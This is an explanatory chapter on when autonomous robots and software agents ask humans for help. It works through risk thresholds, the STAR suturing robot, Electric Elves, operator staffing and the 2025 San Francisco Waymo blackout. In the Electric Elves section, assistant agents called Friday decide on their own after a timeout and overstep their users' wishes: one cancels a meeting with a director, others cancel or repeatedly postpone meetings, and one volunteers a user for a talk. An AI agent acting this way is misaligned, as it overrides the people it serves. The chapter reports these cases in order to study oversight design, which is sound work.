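Engineers can place the main risk check at the last point where the robot can wait safely, which is why the valve robot compares its risk score with the threshold before each turn. If the score rises during a turn, the robot needs a different response, such as finishing the turn slowly or winding the wheel back, because the safest place to wait may be at the beginning or end of the movement.

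### Takeover requests in driving

The United Nations adopted Regulation 157 in 2020 for cars that keep their lane without the driver's help. Such a car has to monitor whether the driver is available, based on signs such as blinking, head movements and use of the controls. When the driver needs to take over, the car issues a transition demand. If the driver doesn't respond, the car begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, slowing down with its hazard lights on and aiming to brake no harder than 4 m/s². It must wait at least ten seconds after the demand before beginning the manoeuvre, unless it has a severe fault.

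The original rules covered speeds up to 60 km/h, and an amendment in 2022 raised the limit to 130 km/h. At 60 km/h, a car travels 167 metres in ten seconds and needs another 35 metres to stop at the target braking rate. At 130 km/h, the total is about 520 metres. The car has to drive safely by itself over that distance, so the ten seconds help only with problems it can predict well in advance or handle without the driver.

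In March 2018, an Uber test car without that margin struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her and failed to predict her path. It detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact, then held back its response for one second, a delay the developers had added to avoid sudden braking on false alarms. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, when the car was about 3.5 metres away.

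No driver could have responded in that time. Uber relied on the human operator to watch the road and intervene without an alert, but she had been looking at her phone. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes. The one-second delay had the same purpose as the filters in a switching rule, and it used up most of the remaining warning time. An engineer who adds a filter has to subtract its delay from the time the person has to respond.

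### The suturing studies

The Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR) stitches soft tissue with a motorised tool on a robot arm. Kam, Wei and colleagues used it to close a synthetic vaginal cuff, a model of the opening left after a surgeon removes the uterus (*Autonomous System for Vaginal Cuff Closure via Model-Based Planning and Markerless Tracking*, 2023). The cuff was 5 cm across, with a wall 5 mm thick. A depth camera located its edges, and the software planned stitches along them.

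An earlier version of STAR, tested in 2021, estimated how confident it was that it could place each stitch correctly without help. If its confidence was high, it placed the stitch. Otherwise, it asked the operator whether to adjust the tool's position. On synthetic tissue, it predicted whether autonomous placement would succeed with 94.74% accuracy. It placed 85.4% of stitches correctly when fully autonomous, and 98.1% with human intervention in 25% of stitches.

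If 85.4% of stitches succeed without help, a predictor that always forecast success would be right 85.4% of the time, so the prediction accuracy is less impressive than it looks. The interventions were still worthwhile. Kam and colleagues report that the operator intervened on 13 of 52 stitches. If STAR alone would have misplaced 14.6% of those 52, about eight would have failed, and with help only one did. The operator therefore intervened about twice for each failure prevented. This is worthwhile if a misplaced stitch is more than about twice as bad as an intervention, which is easy to accept in surgery.

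Kam and colleagues also describe the 13 stitches as failed placements, but that would mean a success rate of 75%, not 85.4%. Elsewhere they say these stitches needed manual repositioning, which fits the other results better.

In the 2023 version, the team reduced the need for help by improving the robot's planning. The old planner chose where to put the tool but kept it at a fixed angle, so the tool could collide with a curved edge. The new one tries several positions and angles for each stitch and favours those with the most tissue inside the tool's jaw and the least in the way of its tip. In a test without needles, the jaw fitted over the edge at 35 of 36 planned points (97%), compared with 66% for the old planner.

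The team then had STAR close four cuffs from end to end. The share of stitches that needed manual repositioning fell from 25% to 2.3%. This was one stitch, at a fold in the tissue where the needle could not have gone in correctly without help. When a robot often requests help, improving its planner may therefore achieve more than improving the gate.

Although the paper gives the level of autonomy as 97.7%, each stitch was semi-autonomous because an operator had to approve the approach, the firing of the needle and the tightening of the thread. The remaining 2.3% corresponds to one corrected stitch in 43 or 44, so the operator gave about 130 approvals and made one correction.

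In the bowel operations, Saeidi and colleagues asked less of the operator. STAR took new images after each stitch and compared the tissue's position with the plan. If the tissue had moved more than 3 mm, STAR prompted the operator to start and approve a new plan. Otherwise, it suggested keeping the old one. This threshold is a distance, so it doesn't correspond to any particular probability of a misplaced stitch. The operator also watched for missed stitches and had STAR repeat them after a small adjustment.

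STAR completed more than 83% of the suturing autonomously. In the team's earlier open surgery, where the operator had to monitor every step, it completed 57.8% of stitches without adjustment. The improvement came from several changes, including better tracking and collision prediction, so it can't be credited to the 3 mm rule alone.

A still earlier version estimated confidence in the operator as well as the robot. *A Confidence-Based Shared Control Strategy for the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR)* (2018) describes a task in which the robot and operator had to cut along a pattern on pig fat while blood hid part of the line. The researchers first measured how accurately each followed a pattern, then used the results to build a confidence model for each and a function that divided control between them. Cutting accuracy improved by 6.4% over manual control, and the operator's working time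 fell to 44% of the manual time. Modelling both is useful because blood that hides the line from the robot's camera may also hide it from the operator.

### Attention and needless requests

An operator who has given 130 approvals and made one correction has little reason to study the next request closely. Better calibration doesn't remove this problem. Valve turns that a perfectly calibrated robot rates at an 8% risk of failure would succeed without help 92% of the time, so an operator who approved all of them without looking would nearly always see a good result.

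The effect on the threshold is easy to calculate. Let a be the share of requests that the operator really checks. When she checks, 1% of turns fail. When she approves without looking, the robot carries out its original plan and fails with probability p. With help at 4 units and a failure at 100, asking is worthwhile only if

p > 0.01 + 0.04/a

If she checks every request, the threshold is 5%, as before. If she checks half, it is 9%, and if she checks a quarter, it is 17%. At the seventh valve, where p is 8%, asking leads to an average loss of 8.5 units if she checks half the time, compared with 8 for working alone. These figures assign the same loss to a careless approval as to a careful one. A careless approval probably takes less of her time, but it still interrupts her and keeps the robot waiting.

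A manager who lowers the threshold to be cautious can therefore make the plant less safe. The extra requests are for turns that are even more likely to succeed, so the operator may check fewer of the requests that matter. The formula doesn't predict how quickly her attention would fall, so the plant would have to measure this.

One way to measure a is to include test requests that pair a recorded image with a grip known to be bad. Airport security uses a similar method, adding images of weapons to the X-rays of real bags. If the operator rejects seven bad grips out of ten, a is roughly 0.7 and the threshold should be 6.7%. The robot must not act on her answers to the tests, and the tests add to her work.

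The design of the request also affects how carefully the operator considers the grip. If the screen shows a recommended grip and an "approve" button, her quickest response is to press it. If it shows three possible grips with none selected, she has to look at them before answering. The second design takes longer, so it makes most sense for the valves where a failure would do the most damage.

If requests are too rare, the operator may also lose track of where the robot is and what it has done. At 30 turns an hour, she gets a request about every 11 minutes with an ask rate of 18%, but only every 100 minutes with a rate of 2%. If she has lost track, the three seconds allowed for understanding the situation would be too short. Including the location, the planned movement and the reason for the downgrade in the request saves her working them out, but doesn't help if she is away from her desk.

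### When nobody answers

Scerri and colleagues encountered this problem with Electric Elves, an office software system that gave each member of a research group an assistant program called Friday. Friday rescheduled meetings, ordered meals and put its user forward for presentations.

The first version learned two sets of rules from its user's past answers, one for what to do and one for when to ask. When the rules told Friday to ask, it waited indefinitely for a reply, while the user's colleagues sat in the meeting room. The researchers then added a time limit. If the user didn't answer within five minutes, Friday made the decision itself. The system ran around the clock, and some of the results were bad:

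- One Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had over-generalised from its training examples.
- Another cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time limit forced it to decide.
- One postponed the same meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- The Friday that cancelled the meeting with the division director also volunteered its user for a presentation that he didn't want to give, after the time limit had run out.

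Because of the time limit, Friday could still make the decision itself in cases where the rules required it to ask. A valve robot with the same design would refer a difficult grip to the operator, get no reply for five minutes and then use the grip anyway.

Scerri and colleagues replaced the fixed limit with transfer-of-control strategies, which are planned sequences of steps that end when someone makes the decision. H means giving the decision to a human, A means giving it to the software agent, and D means changing the arrangements with everyone else to gain time, for example by postponing the meeting. H(5)A means asking the human, waiting up to five minutes and then letting the agent decide. HDA means asking the human, postponing if there is no answer, and letting the agent decide if there is still none.

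To compare strategies, the model uses four quantities:

- the expected quality of each party's decision, including the cost of mistakes;
- the probability that each party will respond by a given time;
- the cost of waiting, which depends on how long the decision takes;
- the cost of a D step and the amount of time it gains.

For a strategy that waits until time T and then lets the agent decide, the expected value is

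∫₀ᵀ P(t) [Q_H − W(t)] dt + P(no reply by T) × [Q_A − W(T)]

Here P(t) is the probability density of a reply at time t, Q_H and Q_A are the qualities of the human's and the agent's decisions, and W is the penalty for waiting. The first part covers replies that arrive in time, and the second covers cases where no reply does.

At the seventh valve, a turn with the operator's help costs 5 units on average and a turn alone costs 8, so her reply saves 3. Suppose she takes five minutes to reply on average, the figure Scerri and colleagues give for users at their workstations. The waiting robot holds up other work, and the cost of each further minute rises steadily, from nothing at first to 0.1 units per minute after one minute, 0.2 after two, and so on. The robot should stop waiting when another minute costs as much as the likely saving from a reply:

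0.1 × T = 3 ÷ 5, so T = 6 minutes

With this limit, the average cost is 6.7 units, compared with 7.5 for waiting without a limit and 8 for turning the valve alone immediately.

How long the robot should wait depends on the person and the valve. Users contacted through a handheld device took an hour to reply on average. If the valve operator were that slow, the robot should wait only half a minute, since another minute would be unlikely to bring an answer. At a steam valve with the same 8% risk, where a failure costs 500 units, her help saves 31 units and the limit rises to 62 minutes. A fixed five-minute limit would be too long for the slow operator and far too short at the steam valve. The model explains Friday's failures in the same way. A five-minute limit works well when the user and the software make similarly good decisions, but very badly when the user's decisions are ten times as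 good.

Scerri and colleagues prove that the agent should eventually take back the decision if, at some point, the expected harm from further waiting exceeds the advantage of a human decision. If each minute of waiting does the same harm and the chance of a reply stays constant, that comparison never changes, so an agent that was right to ask should wait indefinitely. A time limit makes sense when each further minute does more harm or a reply becomes less likely.

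Postponing is most useful when the chance of a reply is moderate. If a reply is very unlikely, the extra time probably won't bring one, and a user who is very likely to reply will probably do so soon anyway. The best number of postponements depends on the situation. The third delay to a meeting annoys people more than the first, so one long postponement can be better than many short ones. Friday did not plan its postponements this way when it moved a meeting 50 times.

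To choose among strategies, the researchers used a Markov decision process, a method for planning a series of actions with uncertain results. It tracks who has control, whether anyone has replied and how much time has passed, then finds the action with the best expected result. Friday used this method for several months and made many thousands of decisions about its own autonomy. Scerri and colleagues judged these decisions consistently sensible, although a bad decision in an office usually wastes an hour rather than injuring someone. Users also wanted some control over the reasoning, so the researchers added safety constraints that could forbid or require an action.

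For most of Friday's decisions, the best strategies ended with the software deciding. In a physical robot, that last step can differ from the action that prompted the request. Under Regulation 157, a car whose driver doesn't respond brings itself to a stop. The valve robot can also leave the valve for later, which is a D step. If leaving and coming back carries an average penalty of 7 units, it is better than turning the valve alone, which carries a penalty of 8, and the robot should move on after four minutes instead of six.

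The plant's engineers could combine these steps as follows:

1. The robot enters its hold state and sends the operator the image, the planned grip and the reason for the downgrade.
2. If she hasn't answered after 30 seconds, it alerts a second operator as well.
3. If neither has answered after four minutes, it leaves the valve, records it as still open and goes on to the next one.
4. If the valve is already partly turned, the robot keeps its grip and triggers an alarm that the shift supervisor has to acknowledge.

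A safety constraint forbids the robot to treat silence as approval at any step.

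## Many robots sharing few operators

An operator who looks after several robots may be slow to answer one because she is busy with another. A lower threshold makes these delays more common, since every robot in the fleet asks for help more often.

### How many robots one person can serve

Crandall and Goodrich, in *Experiments in Adjustable Autonomy*, plot a robot's effectiveness against neglect, which is roughly the time since an operator last attended to it. A remotely steered robot can be very effective, but its effectiveness drops almost immediately once the operator turns away. A fully autonomous robot is less effective at its best, but neglect doesn't make it worse. Robots that follow waypoints set by the operator fall in between. Crandall and Goodrich compare neglect to a communication delay, like the 45 minutes a signal takes to reach Mars and return, except that the operator causes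 the delay by choosing to help another robot.

A robot's neglect time is how long it can work usefully before it needs attention. For a robot with an autonomy gate, this is the average time between requests. The service time is how long the operator spends on each request. While one robot works alone, the operator can serve others, and she has to be free again when the first one asks. This gives

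robots per operator = neglect time ÷ service time + 1

The hypothetical valve robot starts a turn every two minutes. In the trial runs, it requested help on 30%, 18% or 9% of turns, depending on the threshold. Suppose the operator needs three minutes to read a request, answer it and watch the turn.

| Threshold | Ask rate | Neglect time | Robots per operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 30% | 6.7 min | 3.2 |
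| 5% | 18% | 11.1 min | 4.7 |
| 8% | 9% | 22.2 min | 8.4 |

These are upper limits, which the operator could reach only if she worked without a break and each request arrived just as she finished the previous one.

### A hundred robots and twelve operators

Suppose a company runs 100 improved valve robots with a shared team of 12 operators. Each robot requests help on one turn in 15, so it runs for an average of 30 minutes between requests. Each request still takes an operator three minutes on average, so a robot spends about 3 of every 33 minutes with an operator, and about nine operators are busy at any time. If the running and service times vary randomly around these averages, about a quarter of requests have to wait, but the average wait over all requests is only 11 seconds.

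Then steam drifts across the site and raises every risk score by three percentage points. Before the steam, one turn in 15 scored above the 5% threshold, and another four in 15 scored between 2% and 5%. Those four are now above the threshold too, so the robots ask for help on one turn in three, and their neglect time falls to six minutes.

| | Normal day | With steam |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per hour if nobody had to wait | 182 | 667 |
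| Requests the operators can answer per hour | 240 | 240 |
| Robots working alone | About 90 | 24 |
| Robots with an operator | About 9 | 12 |
| Robots waiting | Fewer than 1 | 64 |

The last three rows of the second column follow from the operators' capacity of 240 answers an hour. At that rate, each of the 100 robots gets an answer every 25 minutes. It works alone for 6 of those minutes and spends 3 with an operator, so it waits for the other 16.

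About 40 robots are waiting after six minutes, which leaves little time to call in more staff. If the steam lifts and every waiting robot still needs its answer, the backlog takes about half an hour to clear, because the operators have little spare capacity even on a normal day.

A shared team works well when the robots' problems are unrelated, because when one robot has trouble, another is usually running smoothly. The steam affects all the robots at once, so their requests are correlated. The size of the surge depends on how many turns normally score just below the threshold. If only one turn in 15 had scored between 2% and 5%, the neglect time would have fallen to 15 minutes, and the operators would have had to answer 333 requests an hour instead of 667.

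### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Many traffic lights went dark, and Waymo robotaxis stopped at junctions and in traffic lanes. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car may also ask a remote agent to confirm that it can proceed. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog, and some cars waited too long for an answer. Waymo has not said that a single numerical threshold governs these requests.

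Waymo (2026) stated in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) that its cars detected some dark signals as early as noon and had no notable trouble with them for the first few hours. Requests rose far above their usual level at about 5 p.m., and Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that counted as needing outside help. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. The 1,593 stops include some caused by ordinary traffic, so the figure doesn't measure the backlog directly. Neither of Waymo's accounts gives the number of requests or how often an agent told a car to wait, so outsiders can't tell how many requests were necessary.

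The city's records show some of the consequences. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) cites 42 reported incidents involving autonomous vehicles that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. Waymo knew of two cases in which first responders had moved its cars, but the city had documented at least four.

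It isn't clear how much problems with the mobile networks contributed to the delays. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the blackout had disrupted the networks, and that experts suspected the cars had lost contact with the remote agents. In an email quoted in LightSource's *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout?*, a Waymo spokesperson also blamed some of the delays on the outage's "impact on local connectivity". Waymo's January filing attributes the slow responses to the volume of requests and doesn't mention the networks. The cause affects the remedy, because adding agents wouldn't help cars that had lost their connection.

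Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, called the disruption an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars, Fortune reported. He thought Waymo couldn't handle so many cars needing help at once and should have suspended the service as soon as they began to have problems. Waymo suspended it almost an hour after the surge began, which supports his criticism on that point. But the software also helped cause the surge, since it determined when the cars asked for help. Waymo says it introduced the confirmation checks during its early deployment and is now adapting them to its current scale.

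Waymo responded with a software update that gives the cars information about regional power cuts, so they can cross dark junctions more decisively and send fewer requests for help. It also added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. The company has not published any test of how these changes would perform in another blackout.

### Staffing figures and the regulators' response

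Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). The agents answer questions from the cars but don't monitor them continuously. If all 3,000 cars were on the road, each agent would serve about 43. By the formula above, the average car would have to run at least 42 minutes between requests if each request took one minute, or 84 minutes if each took two.

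Nobody outside the company can check whether the cars run that long. Senator Edward Markey asked seven autonomous vehicle companies how often their remote staff intervene, and all seven refused to answer. His office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) also found no federal standards for this work. According to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), one Waymo manager said at a city hearing in March 2026 that the company can add agents to match demand. Another said it had improved its staffing for major incidents but couldn't say how many people it had added.

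Since July 2026, a California law has required operators of autonomous vehicles to provide a phone line on which first responders can reach a person within 30 seconds. The law doesn't cover requests from the cars. San Francisco has asked the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) to also require emergency plans that scale with the size of a company's fleet. The CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), in the same proceeding, was still a proposal in early September.

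Waymo cars blocked traffic in San Francisco again on 4 July 2026, after a fireworks display. SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026) reports that a line of cars waited behind a disabled one instead of driving around it. Waymo blamed extreme congestion, and the published accounts don't mention a surge in requests for help, so the two events may have had different causes. The second still shows how one stopped robot can hold up several others. Later that month, a member of Congress proposed federal standards to keep robotaxis from blocking emergency responders and junctions (Pho, 2026, *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos*).

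### Detecting a common cause

A fleet can detect a shared disturbance by counting requests. On a normal day, the 100 valve robots send about three requests a minute. If the requests are independent, ten or more would arrive in the same minute only about once in 15 hours. In the first minute of the steam, about 14 arrive, so an alarm set at ten requests a minute would go off about nine times out of ten. Grouping the requests by place and stated reason would show the operators what the robots have in common.

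An alarm based on requests can still be late. In San Francisco, it would probably have sounded at about 5 p.m., when the surge began, although the cars had been detecting dark traffic signals since noon. An alarm based on the dark signals could have given Waymo several hours to prepare.

The software also has to decide which requests to answer first. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, speculates that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests may have caused much longer delays during the blackout than a lack of staff alone would have. He also notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so the agents may have needed to free particular cars first. A system that treats each car separately would not account for this. Waymo has since introduced a form of triage, according to a summary of the March hearing by SFCTA, the county's transportation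 authority.

### One answer for many robots

If all 64 valve robots are waiting for an answer to the same question, such as whether the haze in their images is only steam, one operator could answer it for all of them in three minutes. Handling each robot separately would occupy all 12 operators for 16 minutes.

A shared answer also spreads any mistake. Suppose an operator is wrong 1% of the time. If 64 robots each get an independent answer, usually at most one answer is wrong. If they all share one answer, there is a 1% chance that all 64 act on a mistake. The average number of mistakes is the same, but sharing makes it far more likely that every robot is wrong at once. A robot can't always catch such an error. All seven companies told Markey's office that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, yet federal investigators found that a Waymo car had passed a school bus that had its stop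 sign extended after a remote agent gave the car incorrect information.

The answer therefore has to be about something all the robots share. During the blackout, a message that the power was out would have been true for every car in the affected area, but a message that cars could cross might have been wrong at some junctions, because police officers were directing traffic by hand. Waymo's new system marks the blackout region and leaves each car to judge its own junction, which limits the damage if the general information is misleading.

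### Suspending service early

With a neglect time of six minutes, each operator can serve three robots, so the 12 operators can serve 36. If the company parked the other 64, 24 robots would be working alone and 12 would be with an operator, the same numbers as when all 100 were in service. Parking the 64 robots would therefore lose no work, and they would be somewhere safe instead of wherever they were when they needed help.

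This supports Koopman's view that Waymo should have suspended the service earlier. Parking also takes time, which is another reason not to delay. The city received the most incident reports between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service.

A suspension can leave passengers without a ride. Sam Cooper, who manages Waymo's incident response, told the hearing that the company hadn't cancelled trips immediately because it wanted riders to reach their destinations safely, The Voice of San Francisco reported. Waymo could have stopped accepting new passengers while it completed those trips. In ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026), Smith argues that suspensions can only be a short-term measure because people such as hospital staff still have to get to work during an emergency.

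### Adding operators

The company would need at least 34 operators to keep all 100 valve robots in service during the steam, although only about nine are busy on a normal day. According to the blog Awesome Capital (2026), a bill introduced in California in 2026 would require similar staffing for robotaxis, with one person for every three vehicles, or 1,000 people for a fleet of 3,000.

A reserve of trained staff with other duties would cost less than a permanent team of 34, but they would have to start answering requests within minutes to prevent a long queue. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants federal rules to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). A backup centre would help if the main one lost power, but the cars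 would also need a second way to communicate if the local mobile network failed.

### Raising the threshold when operators are busy

The cost-based threshold already accounts for queues, because the cost of help includes the time a robot spends waiting. If an idle valve robot costs the plant 0.25 units a minute, a 16-minute wait adds 4 units to the usual 4 for help, and the threshold rises from 5% to 9%. The robots then ask for help less often, which shortens the queue, and a shorter wait justifies a lower threshold. The threshold should therefore follow the current wait instead of staying at 9%.

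Raising the threshold from 5% to 8% would bring requests back to their normal level, since the steam raised every score by three points. If the steam only blurs the camera images, the scores are three points too high, and at 8% the robots make the same decisions as on a clear day. But if it also makes the handwheels slippery, the higher scores are right, and the robots would work alone on turns with a true risk of 5% to 8%. If those risks are evenly spread, 6.5% of these turns would fail, compared with 1% with an operator's help, so the plant would accept more failures in the worst conditions.

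Both cases have the same risk scores, so the gate treats them the same way. An operator could have a few robots test their grip on the handwheels before anyone raises the threshold for the rest.

A robot can also leave a valve for later instead of turning it alone. If doing so with an ordinary valve leads to an average loss of 7 units, as in the earlier example, the robot should never turn one alone at a risk above 7%, however long the queue is.
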